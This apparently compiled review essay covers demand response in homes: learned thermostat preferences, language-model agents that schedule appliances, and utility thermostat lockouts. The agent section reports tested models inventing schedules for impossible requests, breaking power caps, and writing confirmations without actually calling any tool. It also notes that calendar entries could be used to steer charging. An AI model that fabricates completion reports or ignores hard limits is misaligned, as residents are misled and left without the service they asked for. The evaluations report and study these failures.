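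People who cut their heating because they are poor leave the same thermostat record as people who like a cool house. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) notes that residents trying to save energy may already be at the edge of their comfort zone, so a further change during a demand-response event can cause extreme discomfort. A controller that treats a low set-point as a sign of tolerance would cut heating most in these homes.

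About 3% of the households that Méndez and colleagues studied kept the factory's schedule names but set the heating to around 65 °F (18 °C) when at home, 60 °F (16 °C) when asleep and 58 °F (14 °C) when away. The researchers describe this as a deliberate strategy to save energy and call these households prime candidates for automated demand response. They may be right about most of them, since the sample leans towards higher incomes, but no one can tell from thermostat records which households are saving out of need.

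A comfort weight measures what a resident will pay for comfort, so even an accurate estimate may not show how much the cold harms her. A poor resident may accept a cold evening for 50p because she needs the money. A hard lower limit on the temperature protects her better.

A system can also create a habit and later wrongly treat it as a preference. Méndez and colleagues recommend that manufacturers ship default schedules that suit the grid, because this change could reach about 2.2 million Californian households that would probably never alter the settings. This could be effective at reducing peak demand, but a program trained on data from those homes a few years later would treat the manufacturer's choice as the residents' own. To reduce this error, the system needs to record whether each setting came from the manufacturer, the controller or a resident.

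Thermostat records also combine the adjustments of everyone in the home, and whoever changes the temperature most often has the most influence on what the system learns. In *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a review of 541 studies, Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) identify a tension between tailoring heating to individuals and the negotiation among people who share a home. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, a household's probability of accepting a plan is the average of its members' probabilities. If two members are 95% likely to accept and the third only 20%, the average is 70%, and the plan will usually go ahead despite the third member's objection.

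### Learned preferences compared with stated ones

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) compared asking residents what they want with learning it from their behaviour, in 30 British homes over four weeks in early 2015. The price of energy changed every half-hour between 5p and 35p. Each household had a £100 budget for heating and kept whatever it did not spend. Ten households used sliders to state what temperature they wanted at different prices. The other twenty, split between two designs, had thermostats that used Bayesian updating to learn this from residents' adjustments. The study found no significant differences between the three designs in the temperatures people chose, their response to prices or their savings. With only ten homes per design, it could have missed a moderate advantage for any of them.

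Interviews with 26 of the households revealed weaknesses in the learning designs. The program used only the price and the temperature residents chose, so it could not learn that one woman wanted her home cooler at night. Another resident came home to an overheated house and thought the thermostat had learned to keep it warm at that price.

In one learning design, the program treated each button press as uncertain evidence of the resident's preference, so residents sometimes had to press several times to move the set-point by half a degree. This is a reasonable way to estimate a preference, but a person who presses the button usually expects the set-point to change. The other design changed the set-point immediately and returned to its learned temperature after an hour. Its users were more likely to misunderstand what it was learning, and some thought it was copying the temperatures they chose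 at particular times of day.

Stated preferences can be wrong too. One woman who used the sliders found her house freezing, saw that the price had reached 35p, and changed her lowest set-point. Residents generally found their limits by trial and error, so a stated limit has to be easy to change.

In Wu and colleagues' newer study, 584 participants judged plans on behalf of characters assigned to them. They accepted 72.1% of plans from the agent that used a questionnaire and a memory of past feedback, 45.2% from another language-model agent, and 25.7% from model predictive control. The three systems differed in many ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of learning.

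A separate simulation comes closer to doing so. Wu and colleagues kept each heating and appliance plan the same and removed one source of information at a time. Acceptance fell from 77.1% to 65.7% without the memory of past feedback, and to 45.7% without the four-question questionnaire, so the questionnaire contributed more than the learning did. Language models played the residents. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) warns that simulated occupants are based on uncalibrated assumptions about real people's thermal preferences. Wu and colleagues' simulated acceptance rates differed from the human ones by an average of 5.3 percentage points, but the humans were also playing roles.

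Replacing personalised explanations with a generic one reduced acceptance the most, to 37.1%, even though the plans were identical. A system that learns from acceptances could therefore get better at persuading residents without learning how warm they want to be.

Neither study shows that learned preferences work better than a simple stated limit, and neither tests the simplest alternative, a single minimum temperature. For now, it makes sense to let residents state the limit and to use learning only for choices within it.

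### Letting residents correct the profile

Korus-Du and colleagues warn that automated heating may be inappropriate and hard to correct when inferred preferences don't match what residents feel. The learning thermostats in the British trial addressed this with a page showing the learned temperature for each price band and the past adjustments it was based on. Residents could use sliders to set their own preferences, and did so an average of 6.4 times over the month with one design and 2.5 times with the other. A separate boost button let them turn the heating on for an hour, for a guest for example, without affecting what the program learned.

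Moving a slider also erased the program's earlier evidence, though many corrections don't require erasing all of it. A better profile would show where each setting came from, such as "living room 19 °C, factory default, never changed" or "bedroom 21 °C, learned from six adjustments in January". A resident who had flu in January could then delete those six adjustments and keep the rest.

The profile should also describe the conditions residents want, so that it remains useful when the equipment changes. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes a 15-participant study of this problem in which the second home had a fan instead of the first home's air conditioner and thermostat. A controller in the second home can't apply "air conditioner at 24 °C", but it can still aim for "cool enough to sleep".

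Editable profiles help only residents who open them, and those who have kept the factory schedules for nine years probably won't. The system could instead ask them a specific question, perhaps once a season, such as "The living room fell below 18 °C on twelve evenings last month. Was that all right?" A resident can answer that without opening the settings menu or knowing what a comfort weight is.

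## Language-model agents that take instructions in plain words

A language-model agent takes a resident's plain statement of what they need by tomorrow morning and turns it into settings or commands. Almost anyone can make such a statement, whereas few residents can put a price on a degree-hour. The agent also spares people the settings menu, but it adds a step between the resident and the device where part of the request can be lost.

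### From a sentence to a schedule

Suppose a resident types, "Have the car ready by 6:30 and keep the washing machine off while the baby sleeps." The software sends this sentence to a language model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, which are small programs the model can run by naming them and supplying the values they need. The agent in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) has six tools. One fetches the next day's electricity prices, one reads the calendar, one calculates the cost of every possible running time, and one gets a recommendation from a specialist, which is the same language model with instructions for a single appliance. Of the last two, one commits a start time and the other closes the session with a summary for the resident.

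With tools like these, the request could go as follows:

1. The model calls the price tool and gets tomorrow's prices.
2. It works out that a six-hour charge has to start by 00:30 to finish by 6:30.
3. It runs the cost tool, which shows that 00:30 is the cheapest start that meets the deadline.
4. It looks in the calendar for the baby's sleeping hours, finds none, and assumes 7 p.m. to 7 a.m.
5. It commits the car for 00:30 and the washing machine for 1 p.m., when electricity is cheap.
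6. It writes a reply confirming both.

The reply would look fine, but the wash may wake the baby if she naps after lunch. The model could have asked at step 4 instead of guessing. Other parts of the request are ambiguous too. "Ready" might mean fully charged or charged enough for the school run, and "keep the washing machine off" might mean rescheduling today's load or blocking the machine even when someone presses start. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for smart-home agents, covers when an agent needs to ask for clarification and how it handles spoken corrections.

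El Makroum and colleagues' commit tool turns each start time into a list of 96 ones and zeros, one for each quarter-hour of the day, so the schedule the devices receive includes neither the resident's sentence nor any information about the baby. The agent also handles every request separately. If someone else in the household asks the next day for the cheapest possible wash, the machine could run during the nap.

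### Filling in settings or committing the schedule

In a more cautious design, the language model only interviews the resident and does not choose start times. In *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems* (Michelon, Zhou and Morstyn, 2025), the model asks questions until it has eight values, such as the times the resident leaves and returns, the lowest and highest acceptable temperatures, and the number of electric cars. An optimiser then schedules the heating and charging.

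In the tests, another language model played the residents. The best version of the interviewer stored 97% of the values correctly when the answers were clear and 79% when they were vague, averaging 88%. But a household needs all eight values to be correct. If errors were independent, a resident who gave vague answers would get a fully correct set only about 15% of the time. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same conversations.

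Michelon and colleagues marked strictly, counting "OXFORD" as an error for "Oxford" because the HEMS might not find the weather forecast under that spelling. A wrong departure time is worse because the optimiser would meet an 8:30 deadline that the resident never gave, and nothing would visibly fail.

This design also can't carry out a request that the form has no field for. Michelon and colleagues' system doesn't schedule a washing machine, so it would drop the second half of the request, and the resident would need to be told. An agent that sets schedules itself can attempt anything its tools allow, including requests that no engineer foresaw. But it can also interpret a limit correctly and then break it, which an optimiser with the right settings will not do.

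El Makroum and colleagues describe their home energy management system (HEMS) as the first in which a language model handles every step from the request to the committed schedule. They tested three openly available models in 75 runs, using Austrian prices for a single day. All three found the cheapest time for the washing machine in every run. When the request covered the washing machine, the dishwasher and the car together, Llama-3.3-70B scheduled everything in all five runs, Qwen-3-32B in one and GPT-OSS-120B in none. The agent inferred the car's deadline from a calendar entry for office hours. However, the cheapest charging hours ended before that deadline, so the test did not show whether the agent would accept a higher cost to meet a deadline.

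### Results on ordinary days

Jonah and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, with the same washing machine, dishwasher and car charger that they gave their solver. They ran five language models on 12 days of Agile prices from April to June 2026, including days when the price went below zero. They repeated each combination three times and compared the results with the solver's cheapest schedule. They also tested requests that conflicted with limits. In total, they did more than 1,100 runs.

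They also compared two ways for the model to issue commands. With structured tool calls, the model returns the tool's name and values in fixed fields, so software can execute the call directly. With text commands, the software has to find the command in the model's text.

| Model | Scheduled all three appliances (structured calls) | Found the cheapest schedule (structured calls) | Largest excess cost (structured calls) | Success with text commands | Kept to the limits in conflict tests |
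|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 0% | 94% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 92% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 86% | 4% | 50% | 92% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 100% | 72% | 123% | 75% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 97% | 36% | 9% | 81% | 50% |

With structured calls, every model's typical schedule matched the solver's cost or came within 0.01% of it. Qwen-3's worst day cost more than twice the optimum, and it made most of its errors on days when prices were volatile or negative. Every model was less reliable with text commands. El Makroum and colleagues had used text commands, which may explain why Qwen-3 rarely managed three appliances in their test but always did here. The two agents also differed in other ways that could have contributed.

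Jonah and colleagues then had the three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Claude) plan the same archived week they had used to compare the fixed rules. Each evening the model received the next day's prices and weather forecast, as it would in a real home. The week cost between £24.63 and £25.00, compared with £51.27 with the midnight timer and £24.10 with the best possible schedule. The agents achieved 96.7–98.0% of the possible savings over the timer.

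An ordinary solver's schedule, based only on prices, cost £24.62, a penny less than the best agent's, so the language model added nothing to the savings. Its contribution is to translate a request into a form that a computer can schedule, and in this study the researchers wrote the requests themselves. The running cost is low, at 0.1 to 5 US cents per successful schedule, or up to about $18 a year for one schedule a day.

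Giving the agents more information did not always save money. When Jonah and colleagues let them account for the home's own solar output, the household saved 14p a day in overcast weather but paid 15p more on sunny days. Midday prices were negative on many of those sunny days, so taking electricity from the grid could be worth more than using the solar panels. A resident who tells an agent to "use as much of my own solar as possible" could therefore pay more.

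### When a request conflicts with a limit

The conflict tests used 13 scenarios. In some, the cheapest charging hours ended after the car had to leave. Others involved a 9 kW power cap, a night-shift worker's calendar, a request that no schedule could satisfy, or a price lookup that failed. Compliance, shown in the table's last column, ranged from 92% for Claude to 50% for Llama-3.3.

GPT-4o-mini found the cheapest schedule on every ordinary day, but it broke the power cap in every run that tested the cap. The schedules that broke the cap looked far cheaper than the best permitted ones because they used cheap hours that were off limits. A company that chose a model by comparing bills would therefore have picked GPT-4o-mini.

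Two scenarios left no six-hour gap before the car's deadline, so the right response was to report the problem and not commit to a schedule. Qwen-3 invented a schedule in 7 of its 12 runs on these scenarios and Llama-3.3 did so in 6 of 12, while Claude and Gemini never did.

In 89% of the failed single-appliance runs where Claude used text commands, it wrote a fluent confirmation without calling any tool. A resident would read, for example, that the car was booked to charge during the cheap hours, then find it uncharged in the morning.

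In another scenario, the car had to be ready by 06:30 with no time to spare. Claude and Gemini both scheduled charging to start half an hour too late. With this charger, half an hour provides 3.7 kWh, or roughly a dozen miles of driving, so many drivers would still have enough charge. But both models' explanations stated the deadline correctly, so reading them would not have revealed the error.

Jonah and colleagues also tried adding an instruction that hard limits take priority over cost and that the models must report impossible requests. Across all the scenarios, this raised Qwen-3's compliance from 64% to 79% and lowered Llama-3.3's from 62% to 38%, while Claude's stayed at 92%. Developers can't assume that a sensible instruction will make an agent safer until they have tested it on the model they are using.

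### Checking the schedule before any device moves

Jonah and colleagues conclude that every committed schedule must pass an independent check before any device acts on it. The checker is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules and does not use the model's explanation. It confirms that each appliance runs for its full cycle, finishes by its deadline and stays under the power cap, and that no appliance is missing or scheduled twice. For the car in the example, it would add six hours to the start time, and so accept a start at 00:30 but reject one at 01:00.

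If the language model sets the checker's limits from its own reading of the request, the checker won't catch a misreading. The 1 p.m. wash satisfies a rule against washing between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., but it goes against what the resident actually wanted. Before scheduling anything, the agent could show her the limits, such as "car full by 6:30 tomorrow morning, no washing between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m." She would probably notice that they leave out the nap.

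Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling*, built a checker of this type and tested it with Qwen 3.5, a newer generation of Qwen. Their checker recalculates the whole day, including the indoor temperature, from the proposed start times and heat-pump settings. Only the checker can release a schedule. If a proposal fails, the model gets feedback and tries again. If the model runs out of attempts, the checker rejects the schedule.

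For single appliances, 83.3% of runs produced a schedule that kept to the limits. Heating and cooling were much harder to schedule, because each setting affects every later temperature. In 108 runs, none of the models' own heat-pump plans passed, and a separate repair program had to fix them. The first 54 attempts to schedule a whole home also failed. After Zhao and colleagues changed the feedback to cover all the occupied hours together instead of individual errors, the two largest models passed in all six runs. Each model produced the same schedule three times, however, so the six runs amount to two successes.

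Those two schedules cost 18.6% and 87.8% more than the optimum. The checker enforced the limits but did not reduce the cost. A solver found the cheapest schedule in about 0.05 seconds, while the agents took 34 and 85 seconds. Once the model has translated a request correctly, it makes more sense to have the solver compute the schedule and keep the checker as a second safeguard.

The rules in a checker can also be wrong for the household. In this test, the comfort range of 22–24 °C applied only from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the checker rejected any schedule that ran the heat pump after 6 p.m. The test was set on 1 August and used weather data from the Osaka area. A family at home that evening would probably want cooling, which the approved schedules would not have provided.

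A system that rejects a schedule also needs a fallback. Blocking a schedule that would overload the wiring is safe, but without a replacement the car stays uncharged. Jonah and colleagues suggest passing rejected schedules to an optimiser for repair. If the request is impossible, the agent has to tell the resident before she goes to bed, so that she can change it.

### A calendar entry against the resident's instruction

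In one of Jonah and colleagues' conflict tests, the resident asks for overnight charging but the calendar shows a departure at 05:30. The researchers count the agent as correct if it puts the calendar first. Claude did so in every run, while GPT-4o-mini always followed the resident's instruction. If the researchers had instead counted following the instruction as correct, Claude's overall compliance would have fallen from 92% to 85%, and GPT-4o-mini's would have risen from 65% to 73%.

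Checking the calendar lets the agent account for things a resident forgets. If she has an early flight but asks for "overnight charging" out of habit, she would be grateful for a car that was ready at 05:30. But if she has cancelled the trip and left the entry in place, her instruction is the better guide to what she wants. The entry may also belong to her partner, and then the agent is choosing between two people's needs without telling either of them.

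If nobody can answer a question from the agent, following the calendar is a reasonable default. At worst, the charge is somewhat more expensive, whereas ignoring a real departure could mean a missed flight. But in this test the resident has just typed a message and is probably still holding her phone. She could answer "Your calendar has a 05:30 departure. Is that still right?" in a few seconds. The test gives full marks for overruling her, which rewards developers for leaving the question out.

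El Makroum and colleagues' agent uses the title and time of a calendar event to infer when the car must be charged. Anyone who can add an event to the calendar, such as a colleague sending a meeting invitation, could therefore change when the car charges and what the household pays.

### What residents know and what they write

An agent that works in plain words might help people with little technical knowledge the most. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) asked 85 people to play a homeowner and use GPT-4o, which had the home's appliance-level records, to find five changes that would cut the energy bill. The researchers divided the participants into four groups by their self-rated knowledge of home energy and skill with AI tools.

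The groups did about equally well, matching 63–71% of the recommendations in the researchers' reference answers. Only one of 20 measures, the share of the right appliances that participants identified, differed significantly between them. Jung and colleagues write that people with less AI experience did better on it, but their table shows the reverse, with the less experienced groups at 63–69% and the more experienced at 76–77%. With 20 measures, one such difference could easily arise by chance, so the finding is too weak to support a conclusion in either direction.

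The individual conversations are more informative, although Jung and colleagues picked three to illustrate contrasting patterns. One participant sent very short messages, accepted the advice and matched 80% of the reference answers. A second asked many follow-up questions but never challenged the first recommendations, which didn't fit the data, and matched 20%. The third matched 100% by saying what would not work in that home. This participant rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator, explained which temperatures were too uncomfortable and proposed ceiling fans instead.

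The median message was 16.2 words, about as long as the request about the car and the baby, which left out when the baby sleeps. The third participant averaged 54.6 words per message. El Makroum and colleagues' agent would have refused messages that long, because it rejects anything over 30 words as one of its protections against malicious instructions. The limit is sensible for security, but it also restricts how much a resident can explain at once.

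Participants also could not check GPT-4o's calculations because they could not see the energy records. This matters because the answers are often wrong. In *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings*, He and Jazizadeh (2025) put 120 queries to an agent with data from four real homes. It was accurate on 86% of device-control requests and 74% of scheduling requests, but only 49% of cost estimates.

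### Newer models and occupied homes

All five models that Jonah and colleagues tested have newer successors, which may well do better. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested smart-home agents on 600 tasks in a simulated home where devices take time to run and change the room's temperature or humidity. GPT-4.1 carried out 84% of explicit commands, such as setting a fan speed, but scored only 12–50% on tasks that involved scheduling. It scored lowest on impossible requests to do something at a set time.

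Better models would make fewer errors but would still need a checker. An agent that got 99% of its daily schedules right would get three or four wrong a year, and a million homes using such agents would get about 10,000 wrong schedules a day.

Evidence from people using these systems in daily life is scarce. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* lists a trial with 30 workers in a real office. It lasted about seven and a half weeks, and the reported results were energy savings of 47.9% and a comfort gain of 26.4%. An office is in some ways an easier setting than a home, because nobody sleeps there and a facilities manager can fix mistakes. In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, the 15 participants were 24 to 32 years old and used the system for a single session of 60 to 80 minutes.

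The home studies described here used simulated homes, archived data or people playing a role. None put an agent in charge of appliances in an occupied home, so they can't show how often tired residents would notice that the agent had misunderstood them, or whether they would keep correcting it.

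## Remote control by utilities: how an event works and what field trials found

Under load control, a household agrees in advance to let a utility adjust its devices, usually for a small payment, and the utility picks the day. Residents keep more say if they can cancel the adjustment and notice it in time to do so.

### From a shortage to a payment

Most events start with a forecast that supply will fall short. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislators, lists the usual causes as power-plant failures, loss of wind, extreme heat, and storms that damage transmission lines. Some events happen without any shortage. According to TMJ4's *Customers weigh comfort against savings in We Energies Smart Thermostat program*, the Wisconsin utility We Energies adjusts thermostats during extreme heat to avoid buying expensive electricity, and had seen no problems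 on its grid. Someone who would put up with a hot afternoon to prevent a blackout may be less willing to do so to lower the utility's purchasing costs, even if some of the savings reach customers' bills.

The utility then chooses which homes to adjust. In a regional shortage it can adjust any home in the programme, but if a local line is overloaded, only adjusting homes on that line helps. The utility also decides how much notice to give, which ranged from none to 21 hours in the cases below.

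Utilities often send the command through the thermostat's manufacturer. Under Google's agreement for Rush Hour Rewards, the utility notifies Google of an event, and Google's servers change the thermostat's set-point. A utility that wanted to prevent overrides would therefore need the manufacturer's software to block the resident's command.

When a utility raises the set-point, the air conditioner stays off until the room warms to the new temperature, then runs as usual. We Energies can raise the set-point by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) for at most four hours. A heavily built house with a thermal capacitance of 8 kWh per °C, gaining 6 kW of heat on a hot afternoon, would take almost three hours to warm by 2.2 °C. A lightly built house with half the capacitance and the same heat gain would take about an hour and a half, and its air conditioner would then run as usual for the rest of the event.

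Pre-cooling, or lowering the set-point before the event, makes the pause longer. Cooling the light house by an extra 1 °C would extend it to a little over two hours. However, the air conditioner uses more electricity earlier in the afternoon, and anyone at home is first colder and then warmer than they chose to be.

Some programmes cycle the air conditioner instead, switching it off and on at intervals. With a raised set-point, the air conditioner restarts once the room gets too warm, but simple cycling operates regardless of room temperature and so doesn't limit how warm the room gets.

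To pay for a reduction, the company has to estimate the baseline, which is what the home would have used without the event. In a Canadian field trial reported in *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the baseline was the home's average consumption in the same hours of the previous five weekdays, leaving out days with events. A home that averaged 5.4 kWh between 5 and 8 p.m. and used 4 kWh during an event would have cut its use by 26% and earned one Canadian dollar under the trial's rules.

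A household that knew an event was coming could run the dryer the evening before to raise its baseline. Bailey and colleagues prevented this by giving no more than 21 hours' notice, so households learned of a 5 p.m. event no earlier than 8 p.m. the day before, just as the last baseline period ended. A simple average can also set the baseline too low, because real shortages tend to come on the hottest or coldest days. If a heatwave follows five mild days, a household that let its bedroom get uncomfortably warm may appear to have saved nothing. Bailey and colleagues' randomly timed events largely avoided this problem.

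Other programmes pay a flat amount, so it doesn't depend on a baseline. Austin's municipal utility offers $75 for enrolling and $30 a year, according to the City of Austin's *Austin Energy’s Power Partner Thermostat program boosts enrollment incentives* (2026). In Colorado, Xcel Energy paid $100 for joining its AC Rewards programme and $25 a year after that, according to CPR News' *A heat wave wasn’t the only reason Xcel Energy locked customers out* (2022). Xcel had adjusted thermostats 35 times in six years, or about six times a year, so the annual credit came to roughly $4 an event.

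With a flat payment, a household that cancels every event earns as much as one that cancels none. In a 2019 case before South Dakota's utility regulator, Xcel Energy had to explain why it should pay customers who can opt out of an event. The company said it tracks opt-outs and reserves the right to change the terms for customers who abuse the option, or to remove those customers from the programme.

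### Whether residents can refuse

We Energies says customers can override an adjustment at any time without paying a penalty or losing rewards. But one customer, Rosana Hernandez, told TMJ4 that her thermostat, normally at 75 °F (24 °C), had moved to 77 °F before an event. When she tried to lower it, a message warned that she could lose rewards. She left it alone, and about 20 minutes later it read 83 °F (28 °C).

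Her account is hard to reconcile with the programme's terms. If 83 °F was the set-point, it was more than 4 °F above where she had started. If it was the room temperature, the room was probably already well above 77 °F when she first looked, because few houses warm by 6 °F in 20 minutes. Either way, the warning discouraged her from using an override that the utility says is free, and the utility would count her in its figures as a customer who didn't cancel.

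Other programmes suspend the override in an emergency. Xcel's Minnesota terms, which it submitted as an example in the South Dakota case, let customers opt out of "most Events". On an enrolment page for the same programme, Xcel has promised customers that they can "opt out of any event, any time". The terms may differ between states, but a customer who had read only the promise would not expect to lose the override in an emergency.

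Some rules let a grid operator limit a device's power without asking the household each time. The usual example is section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act, which allows the local grid operator to temporarily reduce power to large devices, such as car chargers and heat pumps, when the lines are at risk of overloading. As usually described, the rule requires the operator to leave the device at least 4.2 kW.

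With a minimum of that size, many drivers would hardly notice the limit. The car in Jonah and colleagues' simulated home needs six hours of charging at 7.4 kW. Two hours at 4.2 kW would leave it 6.4 kWh short, which it could make up in under an hour once the limit ended. Even if the limit lasted all night, charging would take about ten and a half hours, so a car plugged in at six in the evening would be full by five in the morning. Such a driver may lose less than someone who has the right to cancel an event but sleeps through the notice. However, a draughty house may need more than the guaranteed power to stay warm on a very cold night.

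### The Colorado lockout of 2022

On 30 August 2022, with outdoor temperatures above 90 °F (32 °C), Xcel adjusted the thermostats of 22,000 AC Rewards customers and stopped them from changing the temperature back. Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt coal unit in Pueblo, had broken down, and a vice president told CPR News that it failed too quickly for Xcel to give notice. In all 35 earlier adjustments, the company had let households override the change before it took effect.

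Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home, but the thermostat stayed locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C) for hours. He had seen similar messages before and had always been able to override them, and he said he had no idea that Xcel could lock the thermostat. On social media, some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). An air conditioner set to 79 °F should restart long before a room gets that hot, so if the reports are accurate, those homes had weak cooling, a higher set-point or a different kind of control.

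Some residents didn't know they were in a programme. Denver7 reported in a follow-up that Lisa Bledsoe paid $99 for a service call because she thought her air conditioner had broken. She had joined Saver's Switch, an Xcel programme that cycles air conditioners, ten years earlier, but was not in AC Rewards. Another customer, Thomas Nunley, said Xcel locked his thermostat even though he had never signed up or received any rewards. Xcel says all its participants volunteered. Someone else in his home might have enrolled the thermostat, but if nobody did, Xcel took control without permission.

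The lockout probably replaced only a little of the lost power. If each home saved 1.5 kW, a generous guess for homes whose air conditioners would restart at 79 °F, the 22,000 homes together saved 33 megawatts, or about 4% of Comanche 3's capacity. The lock itself added only the savings that residents would otherwise have cancelled. Even if one in five had cancelled, that would have been under 7 megawatts, less than 1% of the plant's capacity. The lockout also brought Xcel national coverage and thousands of social media shares of a story about customers losing control of their homes.

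The case for a lockout is that it may be better than a power outage. When supply falls far enough short, a utility has to cut off whole neighbourhoods in turn, which also stops refrigerators and medical equipment. During hot weather in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) warned that it might need such outages, each lasting up to an hour. It asked everyone to set thermostats to 78 °F or higher between 3 and 10 p.m., and activated both AC Rewards and Saver's Switch. Many people would prefer a locked thermostat to an hour without power. But a lockout helps them avoid an outage only if the extra few megawatts it saves are enough to prevent one, and a lockout that keeps an older person in a hot room can itself do harm.

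Residents may also misunderstand what they have volunteered for. In 2022, the programme's website described it as a way to help on the hottest summer days and didn't mention equipment failures, according to CPR News. Xcel's 2025 announcement attributed the appeal to heat and high demand, whereas O'Connor attributes it to the heat and an unrelated power-plant outage. She adds that Xcel expects a capacity shortage, partly because some of its plants can produce less, and intends to rely partly on demand response. Customers who enrolled to help during heatwaves are therefore also making up for the utility's equipment failures, and may have to do so more often.

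In an online video that circulated in August 2026, a Colorado woman made a similar complaint. She said her thermostat was at 79 °F and displayed a warning that she was not allowed to lower it because the regional grid was under stress. She acknowledged that the programme was voluntary but wanted an easier way for households with infants or elderly residents to opt out. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) identifies the programme as AC Rewards. The Daily Dot could not independently verify the circumstances or her claims. Xcel confirmed the 2022 lockout, but the video alone doesn't establish that a second one took place, because the thermostat may have displayed a warning that she could have overridden.

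### A Canadian trial of automation and effort

News reports show how events go wrong, but not how often. Bailey and colleagues provide much better evidence on ordinary events, from a 17-month trial with a large Canadian utility. The utility sponsored, managed and partly funded the trial, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed.

The researchers started with about 9,000 households that had downloaded the utility's app and found 1,661 that were eligible. These were homeowners in or near a large city who lived in houses, not flats. Each had an electric water tank, electric baseboard heaters as the main heating, or a fast home charger for a car. The researchers randomly assigned the households to three programmes and two comparison groups, and 968 took part. Of these, 603 received events:

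- In the Manual programme, residents had to reduce their use by hand.
- In the Tech programme, the utility installed controllers on water tanks, heaters or car chargers, and residents could turn these devices down from the app.
- In the Central programme, homes had the same controllers, but the utility turned the devices down automatically. Residents could cancel this in the app.

Each household had its own random schedule of about three events a month, always on weekdays, from 7 to 10 a.m. or from 5 to 8 p.m. Residents got a notice 21 hours ahead and another two hours ahead. Because neighbouring homes had events on different days, the researchers could compare a home during an event with other homes at the same hour and in the same weather. In simplified form, they estimated:

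ln(use of home i in hour t) = event effect for i's programme + usual level of home i + level common to all homes in hour t + effect of weather + error

"ln" is the natural logarithm, so the event effect is a proportional change in consumption. For example, an effect of −0.305 multiplies consumption by 0.737, a cut of 26.3%.

| Programme | Accepted the invitation | Average cut during events | Cut when nobody opened the app that day | Cut when someone opened the app that day | Homes with a statistically significant cut |
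|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 42% | 26.3% | 21.8% | 24.6% | 80% |
| Tech | 48% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Manual | 59% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 18% |

The last three columns come from separate estimates for each home, so they don't match the overall averages exactly.

Homes cut their use about five times as much when the utility acted for them. Letting residents switch off the water tank themselves from their phones made no detectable difference on average. In the morning, the Tech homes cut their use by 1.6%, less than the 7.8% cut in the Manual homes. Bailey and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, and the size of both figures depends on which homes they use for comparison.

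Some Tech and Manual households also made large cuts, but this took much more attention. Bailey and colleagues ranked all 603 homes by how much they reduced their use. The top quarter included 63% of the Central homes, 11% of the Tech homes and 8% of the Manual homes. Within that quarter, Central homes opened the app on 32% of days, compared with 54% for Tech homes and 60% for Manual homes.

Fewer people accepted the Central programme than the Manual one, so comparing only participants somewhat exaggerates Central's advantage. Counting everyone who declined as saving nothing lowers the cuts to about 11% per invited home for Central, 2% for Tech and 3% for Manual. Bailey and colleagues also tried several methods, and Central's reduction was at least two to three times as large with all of them.

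Higher rewards had little effect on how much households cut their use. At ordinary events, a household earned $1 for a 10% cut, $2 for 30% and $3 for 50%. At high-reward events, which always took place in the evening, it earned $1, $3 and $6 for the same cuts. Between ordinary and high-reward evening events, the average cut rose from 25.3% to 27.2% in Central, from 6.0% to 6.5% in Tech, and from 3.9% to 4.6% in Manual. None of these increases was statistically significant.

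This is a weak test of whether money matters, because the reward for a 10% cut stayed the same. A Central home that made the average cut earned $1 at either kind of event, while a Tech or Manual home that did so earned nothing. Only households that could reach a 30% cut had more to gain, and they gained just one extra dollar. Bailey and colleagues accept that much larger rewards might work, but argue that utilities would be unlikely to offer them, since the trial's rewards were already in line with peak electricity prices.

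The overall energy saving was smaller than the 26% cut during the event, because consumption in the Central homes rose sharply afterwards as water tanks and rooms warmed up and cars resumed charging. If thousands of homes finished an event at the same moment, they could create a new peak. The utility could avoid this by ending the event at slightly different times in different homes, or by turning devices down only part of the way.

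The trial also differs from the Colorado emergency. Its events were planned, announced in advance and three hours long, and they mostly involved heating, hot water and cars. The trial is good evidence that automation works for loads like these, but not that people would tolerate the same control over their air conditioning in a heatwave.

### What the low cancellation rate means

Residents in the Central programme cancelled the automatic reduction for only 4% of devices. Bailey and colleagues conclude that automation saves people the time and effort of responding. On this view, most residents don't mind if their water tank stays off for three hours, but they don't think earning a dollar is worth the trouble of opening an app.

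The same low rate could also come from inattention. If pressing a button is too much trouble for someone who wants to earn the dollar, it may also be too much trouble for someone who wants to keep the heating on. Bailey and colleagues describe the result as a strong default effect, and a default affects people who object as well as people who don't care.

Comparing Central with Tech shows why the rate cannot be read as 96% approval. Both groups had the same equipment, and most people in both did nothing. If doing nothing reflected their wishes, Central residents wanted to cut their use by a quarter, while Tech residents wanted to carry on almost as before. Such a large difference is very unlikely, because the researchers assigned homes to these programmes at random and similar shares accepted. In at least one group, many people left the device alone for reasons other than preference.

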